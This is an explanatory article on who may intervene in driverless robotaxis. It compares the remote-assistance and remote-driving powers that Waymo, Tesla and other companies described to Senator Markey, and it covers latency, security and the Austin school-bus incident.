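# Who may intervene in a driverless car: remote operators, passengers and police

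## What does it mean to supervise a driverless car remotely?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Sensors and software drive the car, and company staff, sometimes on another continent, help when the software cannot handle a situation alone. These staff are called remote operators, a term that covers anyone outside the car who helps, directs or controls it over a data link. Passengers and emergency crews may also want to intervene by stopping the car, moving it out of a fire engine's way, or getting it away from someone who is threatening the people inside. What each of these people can do depends on the company, the car's design and the law.

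Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to company filings with the state's Public Utilities Commission (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

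Tesla's fleet is smaller and harder to count. Tesla began supervised rides in Austin in June 2025, and by August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running with no supervisor inside, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2 December 2026) used a partly crowd-sourced tracker to put the whole fleet at more than 1,300 cars. Some of these are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has not said how many of its 10 million miles were unsupervised, so the size of its driverless operation remains uncertain.

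In China the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities by October 2026, including some where it was only testing. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and that it ran fully driverless commercial services in Shenzhen, Dubai and other places. In Wuhan, once its showcase, many cars stopped abnormally at the end of March 2026, and Baidu suspended paid rides across the city. In November it was testing in one district there ahead of a phased return, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国*, 2026). Zoox and May Mobility run smaller driverless services in the United States and have published no comparable figures.

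### What the software does by itself

Most of the field takes its terms from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Companies rely heavily on these terms when they describe what their staff can and cannot do.

The driving task (formally, the "dynamic driving task") is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road to respond to what happens there. It does not include choosing a destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform this whole task for a sustained period. J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means the system drives only in certain places and conditions but needs no human standing by to take over there.

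A driverless car must have a fallback for when it can't continue. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when a trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, the car might pull over at the kerb, leave a motorway, or make a controlled stop where it already is. The definition concerns the risk of a crash, so a stationary car with its doors locked can satisfy it while a stranger hammers on the window. Much of the later dispute about intervention arises because the definition doesn't cover that kind of danger.

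### Monitoring, assistance and driving

The 2021 edition of J3016 added separate definitions for remote assistance and remote driving, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. In remote assistance (section 3.23), a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice so that it can continue a trip when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving (section 3.24), a person elsewhere performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear. The notes to the second definition, which FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) reproduces, give the remote driver authority to overrule the automated driving system. They also avoid the popular term "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

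Remote assistants and remote drivers differ in whether the software or the person has final control over the car's movement. An assistant may draw a path on a screen, which the software can reject, while a remote driver steers the car directly with a wheel or keys.

EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), prepared for a European symposium, defines remote monitoring as checking the state of the vehicles, continuously or at intervals, and responding when something is wrong. Dispatch, which means sending cars to pick up people or goods, is a separate category. Remote staff also deal with people. KPMG's (2024) summary of the American industry's guidance lists customer support, contact with the authorities and help for other road users alongside the functions that serve the car.

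That guidance is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued it in 2023, largely to stop people confusing assistance with driving. It describes a general process for assistance and gives examples of events that might trigger a request and data an operator might send back. A companion document of August 2026, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, covers how companies should train and assess the people who provide assistance.

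In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote operators, and most based their answers on a distinction between assisting a vehicle and driving it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks can only advise and that, by design, nobody outside the truck can control its steering, brakes or accelerator. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox made similar statements about their own systems. Of the seven, only Tesla permits direct remote control, at low speed and as a last resort.

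Yet an assistant who proposes a path influences choices, such as which lane to take, that J3016 counts as part of driving. Delegates to a United Nations working group struggled with this, and an earlier draft of their guidance recorded that they had not agreed on definitions. A proposed replacement, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes a system that needs support with tactical functions "while continuing to perform the entire dynamic driving task". That description is coherent only if the software actually checks the advice, because if it accepted every path a person drew, that person would in effect be driving.

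Little public evidence is available on this point. Waymo told Markey that it tests whether the car refuses unsafe paths in every software release, and that the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and found it in line with the 2023 best practice. Markey also asked the seven companies how often remote sessions take place and what share of them change the car's plan, but none gave a figure for either.

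Companies choose which kind of help to build, and they may give too much weight to convenience. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that developers who build their own systems have reason to prefer whichever kind is simpler, but should start from the situations in which their cars will need help.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

Supervising a driverless car remotely can mean watching the road the whole time, ready to step in. It can also mean waiting in a pool of colleagues until a car sends a request, dealing with it and going back to waiting.

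BSI (2023), the British national standards body, counts monitoring the road remotely "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, even if the person never touches a control. Its entry on remote assistance excludes any such intervention. This distinction makes sense because someone whose job is to brake in time has a driver's responsibility and needs to be as attentive as a driver, with a fast connection to the car.

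American robotaxi companies describe remote staff who wait for requests for help. Waymo's current account, *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), states that its agents do not continuously monitor a car or a set of cars. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too many for one person to watch at once. Tesla says its operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox says its staff do monitor the fleet, but they become involved in a particular car's decisions only after it sends a request.

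The arrangement makes large fleets affordable, but somebody or something has to alert the operators. If the software classes the man in front of the bumper as a pedestrian to wait for, it may not send a request, and the operators will have no reason to look. A Tesla passenger can also ask for help and talk to an operator over an audio link. Waymo's cars send an automatic alert after a collision, and a separate team in the United States handles emergencies and speaks with riders and police. However, the operator who answers a question about lanes may know very little about what is happening in the cabin. Motional's agents, for example, have no access to interior cameras or sound.

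### An ordinary request, step by step

Waymo published its first detailed description of remote supervision, *Fleet response*, in 2024. In its example, a car approaches a construction site where workers have set out the traffic cones in an unusual way. The cones close a lane, but the software cannot determine with confidence which one, so it sends a question to a remote operator.

The company's system assigns the request to an available agent who is certified to handle that type of request. The agent sees live pictures from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent then answers the request, for example by indicating that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases, the agent may ask the car to use a particular lane or, when the scene is very confusing, propose a path for it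 to follow.

Meanwhile, the software keeps driving, or keeps the car safely stopped, and continues to work on the problem. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software resolves the great majority of its questions before a person answers. When advice arrives, it checks the advice against current sensor data, because the scene may have changed since the agent looked. The median one-way signal delay between the car and the agent's centre is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, but the whole exchange takes some seconds, including the agent's thinking time. In one recorded case, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it, then moved once the road was clear.

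If the remote operator can't get the car moving, it stays where it is until the software finds a way forward or a roadside crew arrives to drive it away. If the connection to the operator fails, the software is supposed to find a place to pull over on its own.

In Motional's slightly different procedure, the car stops first and sends its own plan with the request. The agent approves the plan or offers another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area, and the software checks the road again before the car moves. Motional also told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, which it credits to better lane-changing and avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether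 its cars need help less often.

Hubbard counted 161,824 Waymo stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. That is roughly 1,760 a day, or one for every 200 miles or so of driving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo had told Markey in February that requests per mile were falling materially over time. Two flat quarters do not refute a claim about a longer period, and a count of stops may miss requests resolved while a car is moving. But the figures suggest that human help is a routine part of the service, and that a fleet of 20,000 cars would need much more of it unless the rate falls.

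### Who might intervene, and how

Everything so far concerns remote operators who give advice, which is the ordinary case. The harder questions involve other people and stronger interventions. Remote operators, passengers and first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) might each advise the car, reposition it (move it a short distance at low speed after it has stopped), stop it, or drive it. The table shows what each combination of person and action would amount to, not what any company or law allows.

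| | Advise | Reposition | Stop | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Answer a question or propose a path | Command or control a short, slow move | Order a halt over the data link | Steer and brake over the data link |
| Passengers | Report a problem or change the destination | Ask for a short move away from trouble | Ask the car to pull over | Take the controls, if the car has any |
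| First responders | Direct the car by hand signals or through company staff | Have a stopped car cleared from a scene | Hold the car where it is | Switch off automated driving and take the wheel |

Repositioning is the hardest remote task to classify under J3016. An operator who tells the car to creep forward and lets the software choose how is assisting, but setting the steering angle and speed looks much more like driving, even over a short distance. Waymo and Tesla have both built tools for slow moves of this sort, with different limits. The distinction matters much more when a hostile person is blocking a car with passengers inside, as in San Francisco in January 2026, than when the obstacle is a traffic cone, because someone must then be answerable for the decision to move.

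## When may remote operators move a driverless car?

Operators at all seven companies that answered Senator Markey can help a stuck vehicle get moving by giving it advice. Only Tesla and Waymo described ways for an operator to move a vehicle more directly, and both keep the speed very low. The table compares the powers that the companies described in their letters of February and March 2026.

| Company | Advice from remote operators | More direct ways to move the vehicle | Limits the company described |
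|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Information or suggestions after the truck sends a request | None | The truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the car proposes | None | The software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, offer another path, or direct the car to move or stop at an unusual scene | None | The car does not proceed if it detects an object in its path |
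| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" in ambiguous situations | None | The software overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path or a new destination | A short nudge forward or back; direct control as a last resort | Takeover at 2 mph or less; a maximum of 10 mph if the software grants access |
| Waymo | Answers to questions, or a proposed path | A prompt to creep forward onto the shoulder of a fast road | 2 mph, a short distance, fixed steering angles, specialist staff |
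| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path | None | The software decides whether and how to follow the guidance |

Markey had also asked for the internal rules that set the speeds, places and vehicle states in which an operator may intervene, but no company sent them. Waymo and May Mobility treat such rules as trade secrets, and Nuro cited security and privacy in withholding detail. The table therefore reflects what each company chose to describe.

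Operators who can only advise a car may still greatly influence where it goes. Motional's agents can direct a car to move away from an emergency scene. Waymo's staff can help a car route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a passenger safety plan that the company sent to California's Public Utilities Commission in January. The software does the steering in both cases, so a car that follows advice could travel further and faster than either of the more direct tools would allow.

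Remote operators at Chinese companies may have wider powers, but the evidence is weak. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, wrote that staff at Apollo Go and its competitor WeRide can drive cars remotely, but cited no source. In its letter to Markey, Waymo implied the same about unnamed Chinese companies. Neither Miller nor Waymo said at what speeds or under what conditions staff can do this.

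### Waymo's tool for leaving a fast road

Waymo designed its tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. The agent belongs to the Event Response Team, which handles Waymo's emergencies. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Markey on 17 February 2026 that the company had never used the tool outside training.

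A car creeping onto the shoulder at 2 mph takes perhaps 11 to 17 seconds to move out of its lane, and a vehicle approaching at 65 mph covers more than 300 metres in that time. This estimate assumes a lane about 3.7 metres wide, the usual width on American freeways, and an S-shaped path of 10 to 15 metres. If the shoulder is clear, creeping onto it is still likely to be safer than standing in the lane until a roadside crew arrives.

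Waymo had the tool for more than ten months before describing it to Markey. A footnote in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), the previous version of the safety plan, says agents can "remotely move" a car at very low speed over a very short distance. In the January 2026 version, Waymo changed "move" to "reposition". Both footnotes give the freeway shoulder as an example of the "very limited circumstances" in which agents may do this, so they do not rule out other uses. McNamara mentioned only the shoulder. A separate passage in the January plan, on hostile people outside the car, lists loudspeaker warnings, the horn and calls to the police among Waymo's responses, but not repositioning.

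It is also unclear how much the software does during the move. Waymo tests whether its cars reject unsafe paths that an agent suggests, but McNamara did not say whether a car can reject this prompt, or whether it stops by itself if someone steps in front of it. If it does both, the agent is giving unusually specific advice. Otherwise, the agent is the only one watching for obstacles and is doing a driver's job, though at less than walking pace.

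Waymo now has few occasions to use the tool in the setting it was designed for. In November 2026 California barred its cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, leaving the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways. A Waymo spokesperson called the restriction temporary, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

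### Tesla's steps from advice to direct control

Tesla gives its operators more power. Karen Steakley, a public policy director at the company, wrote in her letter to Markey that when a car signals for help, an operator can advise it, change its destination or an intermediate point on its route, or alter its path. The operator can also nudge the car, moving it a short distance forward or backward at low speed. Steakley listed the nudge among "discrete vehicle commands", along with locking or unlocking the doors and rebooting systems, but did not say how fast or how far a nudge can move the car.

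Operators may take direct control temporarily, in rare cases, after they have exhausted every other available option. This lets them move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Steakley did not define that phrase or give examples, but it could cover a car stuck across a junction or on a railway crossing, and perhaps one with a threatening person beside it.

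Her account of the speed limits is unclear. In one answer she wrote that operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and that the maximum is 10 mph if the automated driving system grants direct access. In another she wrote that direct input starts only from a standstill. She most likely meant that an operator takes over a stationary car and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the system allows it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, also treats 10 mph as the limit for remote driving. But her first answer could also mean that the limit is normally 2 mph and that the system may allow up to 10 mph.

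The system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car before it accepts any command. It also limits acceleration and may withhold some functions depending on the situation. These precautions make remote driving safer, but also mean it will not always be available. A car that has stopped because of a fault in its steering or computers might fail the check, and someone would then have to fetch it.

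Steakley did not say how often operators take direct control. She also did not answer Markey's questions about crashes and near misses involving remote help, or about what happens when the connection fails. Markey's office called the lack of figures on how often operators step in especially worrying in Tesla's case, because its operators can drive its cars.

### What 2 mph and 10 mph allow

In ten seconds, a car covers about 9 metres (roughly two car lengths) at 2 mph and about 45 metres at 10 mph. The real distances would be slightly shorter because the car needs time to accelerate. A speed of 2 mph is enough to clear a driveway or make room for a fire engine. Crossing a junction 25 metres wide would take 28 seconds at 2 mph but less than six at 10 mph.

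People usually walk at about 3 mph, so someone on foot could easily keep up with a car moving at 2 mph but would have to run to keep up with one moving at 10 mph. Waymo's tool is therefore of little use for getting away from somebody, whatever the company's policy on moving near an attacker. As McNamara described it, the tool also moves the car only forward, which would not help if the person were standing in front. Tesla's nudge can move the car forward or backward.

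Higher speed makes mistakes more dangerous. If the video reaches the operator a quarter of a second late, a car at 2 mph has already moved about 22 centimetres, and a car at 10 mph more than a metre. The faster car also carries 25 times as much energy into a collision, because energy rises with the square of speed. A 2 mph limit therefore gives much better protection than a 10 mph limit to a pedestrian whom the operator has not seen.

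### Is advice a form of driving?

Six of the seven companies say their operators do not drive. Waymo said in February that its service "does not rely on remote drivers", and McNamara told Markey that nobody at the company can start driving a car remotely.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, disputed this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* after a Senate hearing that month. He accepts that Waymo's agents do not have full remote control, but argues that a person can perform part of the driving task without it.

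Waymo had told the senators that an agent's answer is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman replied that the same is true of an accelerator pedal. In modern cars the pedal sends a signal to a computer, which combines it with other information to decide how much force to apply to the wheels, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He also noted that Waymo's description of its car as always "in charge" of the driving task does not rule out a human performing some of that task.

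His main example is a traffic light. If the car cannot tell what colour the light is and an agent tells it, the agent has done something a driver does. The argument extends to choosing a path, which J3016 also counts as part of driving. An agent who draws a route past a parked lorry has chosen the path, even if the software steers.

The companies reply that the car can reject an agent's guidance. Motional says its car will not follow an agent's plan if it detects an object in the way. Zoox says its car will not follow guidance that conflicts with what the car detects, even if the agent was looking at an outdated image. Waymo says its software continues to handle braking and evasive action while the car waits for an agent's answer.

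This reply is convincing when the sensors can detect the danger. A car that detects a cyclist can reject a path through the cyclist, whoever proposed it. The reply is much less convincing when the car requests help with something its software could not work out. For example, software that could not read a traffic light cannot easily check an agent's report that the light is green. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurance for this reason, citing a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

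Passengers also give drivers information without becoming drivers. A passenger might say that the road is clear on the left, but the driver can usually look as well and is responsible for deciding whether to trust the passenger. The comparison works for a robotaxi only if its software can independently check the remote operator's answer.

Miller defends remote assistance by comparing the agents to air traffic controllers, who help pilots through difficult situations without flying the aircraft. He also argues that a car that asks for help when it is uncertain is better designed than one that guesses or freezes. The second argument is good, but the comparison partly supports Koopman. Outside an emergency, pilots must generally follow a controller's instructions, so controllers have real authority over where an aircraft goes.

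Koopman goes further and suggests that a robotaxi may drop to level 2 for tens of seconds while it gets help. At level 2, a car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver supervises it and remains responsible. J3016 allows a vehicle to change level during a journey. But a level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and be ready to act at once, and Waymo's agents do neither. They answer questions and have no brake control. Level 2 therefore seems a poor description of their role, though Koopman is right that they sometimes perform part of the driving task.

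He also challenged Waymo to state in writing, with legal force, that its remote assistants are not drivers. In a letter less than two weeks later, McNamara rejected the term "remote drivers", but he was replying to a senator, and the letter may not have the legal force Koopman wanted. Koopman considers the label less important than whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together. The companies' letters give little evidence of this, because they include no figures for how often advice was wrong or how often a car rejected it.

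### The case for remote driving

The best argument for giving operators more control is that a car can stop in a dangerous place. If the software cannot find a way forward and advice does not help, the car has to wait for someone to come and move it. A remote driver could start moving it as soon as the connection was ready, and a roadside crew would not have to work on foot next to fast traffic.

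Waymo's own tool supports this argument. The company insists that it does not use remote driving, yet it built a way to move a car off a fast road, evidently because it saw that ordinary assistance would not always be enough. Nobody had used the tool by February 2026, which may mean that such cases are rare or that Waymo preferred to send a crew. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company has not published how often its cars have stopped in a freeway lane.

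Sometimes a person at the scene can solve the problem quickly. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who got into an unresponsive Waymo and drove it away. The episode lasted under three minutes. But this requires an officer who is there and has time to move the car.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a useful test of how much remote driving could do. Waymo (2026) described the day to the Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for the reply. From about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, and replies took longer. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service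 at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This total overstates the trouble at junctions, because it includes ordinary traffic delays and cars that people retrieved from parking places. In over 96 per cent of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car by hand. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

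Remote driving would not have helped much with most of these stops. There were too few people to answer the cars' requests, and driving a car remotely would normally take longer than confirming that a junction is clear. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests, and can now tell cars when an area has no power so that they need to ask less often. Remote driving might have helped with some of the few dozen cars that needed retrieving, particularly any that were blocking traffic. It is therefore most clearly useful for a single car stuck in a bad place.

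The power cut in San Francisco also supports Koopman's argument about advice. Some of Waymo's cars would not cross a junction until a remote agent confirmed that they could, so in practice the agent decided when they moved. Waymo told Markey that its software remains in control while it waits for an agent, which was true in San Francisco in the sense that nobody else was steering or braking.

### Hacking, responsibility and the data link

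The simplest objection to remote driving is that an intruder might use it. Interiano made this point for Aurora, whose trucks have no remote controls for an intruder to take over. The argument is strong because this protection does not depend on passwords or on staff following the rules. But an intruder could still send false advice, which the vehicle would have to recognise as unsafe, or try to tamper with the driving software.

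Tesla's operators can drive its cars remotely, so the company relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. Operators cannot connect to a car at will and must identify themselves with a physical device as well as their usual login. Tesla also encrypts the commands and video. The speed limit would reduce the harm an intruder could do, provided that the car enforces it and the intruder cannot switch it off. Even at 10 mph, though, an intruder could drive a car into a junction within ten seconds. Unlocking the doors could be as dangerous as driving the car if somebody outside were trying to get in.

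The companies that only give advice have adopted similar protections. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which should stop an intruder from recording a valid instruction and resending it later. Zoox uses a private wireless network. Waymo gives each agent access only to the tools that agent is certified to use, and its outside audit in 2025 covered cybersecurity. None of the seven letters includes results from attempts to break into these systems, so they do not show how well the protections work.

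Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, partly because foreign laws may apply to their work instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. This objection applies less to the 2 mph tool, which Waymo lets only its American team use.

Remote driving also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a crash. When an operator only advises, the companies say the automated driving system remains the driver. But in Tesla's arrangement, the software grants or refuses access, the operator then drives, and the system continues to limit speed and acceleration. If the car hits someone, investigators may have to ask whether the operator steered badly, whether the software should have refused access, and whether a limit prevented the operator from moving the car out of the way.

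Tesla seems to recognise some of this in its hiring rules. Its operators must have held an American driving licence for at least three years and keep a clean record, and their training includes time behind the wheel. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a licence recognised there, a lower requirement that would be hard to defend if Waymo's agents drove the cars. Miller thinks the criticism of remote assistance is misplaced but accepts that accountability is a real problem when someone in another country has control.

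The connection also matters more when a person is driving. If an adviser's connection fails, the software is still in control, although Markey's office points out that the car may still need a human answer to get out of a dangerous position. If the connection fails while an operator is steering, the software has to take over mid-manoeuvre, in a place where it has already been unable to proceed. Tesla's system checks the connection before it accepts commands, but Steakley did not explain what the car does if the connection then fails. Braking at once would be the obvious response at 10 mph or less, but it could leave the car across a lane or on the railway crossing that the operator was trying to clear.

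## How well can a person at a distance judge what a car should do?

A remote operator always sees the road slightly late, because the car has to record video, compress it and send it over a mobile network before the operator sees it. The operator's reply then has to travel back. Companies usually state the delay, called latency, in one direction only. A full exchange takes about twice as long, even if the operator answers instantly.

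Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. His office published their answers in March 2026, including some from later correspondence.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 milliseconds (median) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
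| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 milliseconds (median) | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to operator, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

These figures are hard to compare, partly because they may not all include the delay from cameras and screens. Motional's video takes almost four times as long to reach its operators as their replies take to reach the car, probably because video contains far more data. The lack of a figure for Tesla matters most, because its operators can drive the cars themselves.

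### What half a second means on the road

A car's speed multiplied by the delay gives the distance it covers before an operator's response can reach it. The table uses a delay of half a second, roughly the round-trip time between a car and Waymo's centres in the Philippines. The last column adds one second as a rough allowance for a person to notice a hazard and react.

| Speed | Distance in half a second | Distance with one second of reaction time added |
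|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.45 metres | 1.3 metres |
| 10 mph | 2.2 metres | 6.7 metres |
| 30 mph | 6.7 metres | 20 metres |

At ordinary city speed, a car would travel another 20 metres before a remote driver responded to a child in the road, and it would then need further room to brake. This is a good reason for the low speed limits that Waymo and Tesla place on direct movement.

An unsteady delay is worse than a steady one because a remote driver can learn to turn the wheel a fixed moment early, but not if the delay keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which remote driving worked better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. The 2024 review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that long and variable delays make it nearly impossible to operate a vehicle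 effectively. Averages and medians don't show this variation. May Mobility has one of the lowest typical delays in the table, but its worst case is about four times as high.

A predictive display can compensate for some of the delay by estimating the car's current position from its speed and steering and showing it to the operator. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman tested one in a simulator with a delay of 150 milliseconds, which they consider typical of current mobile networks (*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, 2025). However, the car's speed and steering give such a display no basis for predicting that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

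Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving, where a person steers the car from a distance, dangerous. It takes this figure from a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The office accepts that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, where the software still brakes and avoids collisions while it waits for help.

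For an adviser, network delay is usually a small part of the total response time. If an exchange takes five seconds, moving the operator from Michigan to the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those five seconds, while the operator is looking at it and deciding. The car checks the scene before it acts, but this check covers only changes that its sensors can detect.

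### A narrower view

Someone in the driver's seat can feel the car brake, hear a siren before the ambulance is visible, and lean forward to see round a parked van. A remote operator has the camera pictures and whatever else the company chooses to send. Zoox's staff can follow what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, while Motional limits its operators to the exterior sensors and cameras.

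Developers expect remote drivers to see the road through a roof camera, which sits higher than a driver's eyes. In 2024, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* noted a lack of studies comparing this view with the one from the driver's seat in urban driving.

Operators need what researchers call situational awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested whether cues that people could feel would improve it. Participants supervised autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft during hazardous events with visual cues, touch cues or both, then completed standard questionnaires about awareness and workload. Touch cues, alone or with visual cues, improved awareness compared with visual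 cues alone and did not increase workload.

This suggests that a better workstation could make up for some of what a remote operator misses. But participants rated their own awareness, so the questionnaire measures how well they thought they understood the scene, and operators can be confident in a mistaken understanding. The participants also watched continuously, whereas most robotaxi operators see nothing of the journey until the car sends a request for help.

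### Joining in the middle

A driver who reaches an awkward junction has been watching the traffic on the way there, but a remote operator may have been helping a car in another city a few seconds earlier. Waymo's agents can replay video of the approach, but that takes time. Waymo and Motional both assess their staff on speed and accuracy in handling requests, and neither explained to Markey how it balances the two.

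The car's software also determines the question, which directs the operator's attention to one detail and may hide how much depends on the answer. This went badly in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a car with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, file HWY26FH007).

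At about 7.55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

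The car was stationary in daylight and clear weather when it sent the agent its query. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The passing traffic may have made the bus look like an ordinary stopped vehicle, or the agent may have seen too little of the bus or answered too fast.

Markey's office cites this incident against the companies' promise that their cars will reject unsafe advice. It casts doubt on that promise, although Waymo's most specific assurance is about unsafe paths. In Austin the agent supplied a fact about the bus, and the lane ahead was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might be about to cross, which is what the flashing lights meant and what the software had prompted the agent to confirm.

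The software had taken the safer course until a person gave it permission to continue. Wrongly answering "no" to a question like this one is far more dangerous than wrongly answering "yes", because it could have led the car to hit a child rather than delaying an empty car for a minute or so. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm the riskier answer, or have the car wait until the stop arms fold away, whatever the agent says. Either change would slow some journeys, but the delay seems acceptable when a bus is loading children.

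Remote operators may account for only a small part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. It said it had already updated every affected car by November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under examination happened after the update. Waymo has not published how many of them involved an answer from a remote operator.

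### Operators in the Philippines

Markey's office asked whether the agent in the Austin case had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's usual latency is 150 milliseconds, and was answering a question about a stationary bus.

The wider dispute is about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce. They need only a licence recognised there. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk because the agents influence how cars behave on American roads without having passed an American driving test. It found no similar policy at the other six companies, though Motional does not require a licence from a few operators who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

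Waymo replies that it teaches its overseas agents American road rules, tests them on each type of request before they handle it, and retrains them every six months. They must also meet a set standard of English and have a clean driving record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told legislators that a foreign licence counts as valid for remote operators, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

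An American licence would give some assurance that an operator knows when to stop for a school bus, but not that they can recognise one quickly on a screen. Waymo's own tests are more relevant to that skill, if they are as demanding as the company says. Markey's office is right that the connection to the Philippines is slower, but a tenth of a second each way matters little to someone giving advice. Waymo could do much to settle the argument by publishing how often agents at each centre give wrong answers to the same kinds of question, since one mistake in Michigan cannot show that the Philippine agents are equally reliable.

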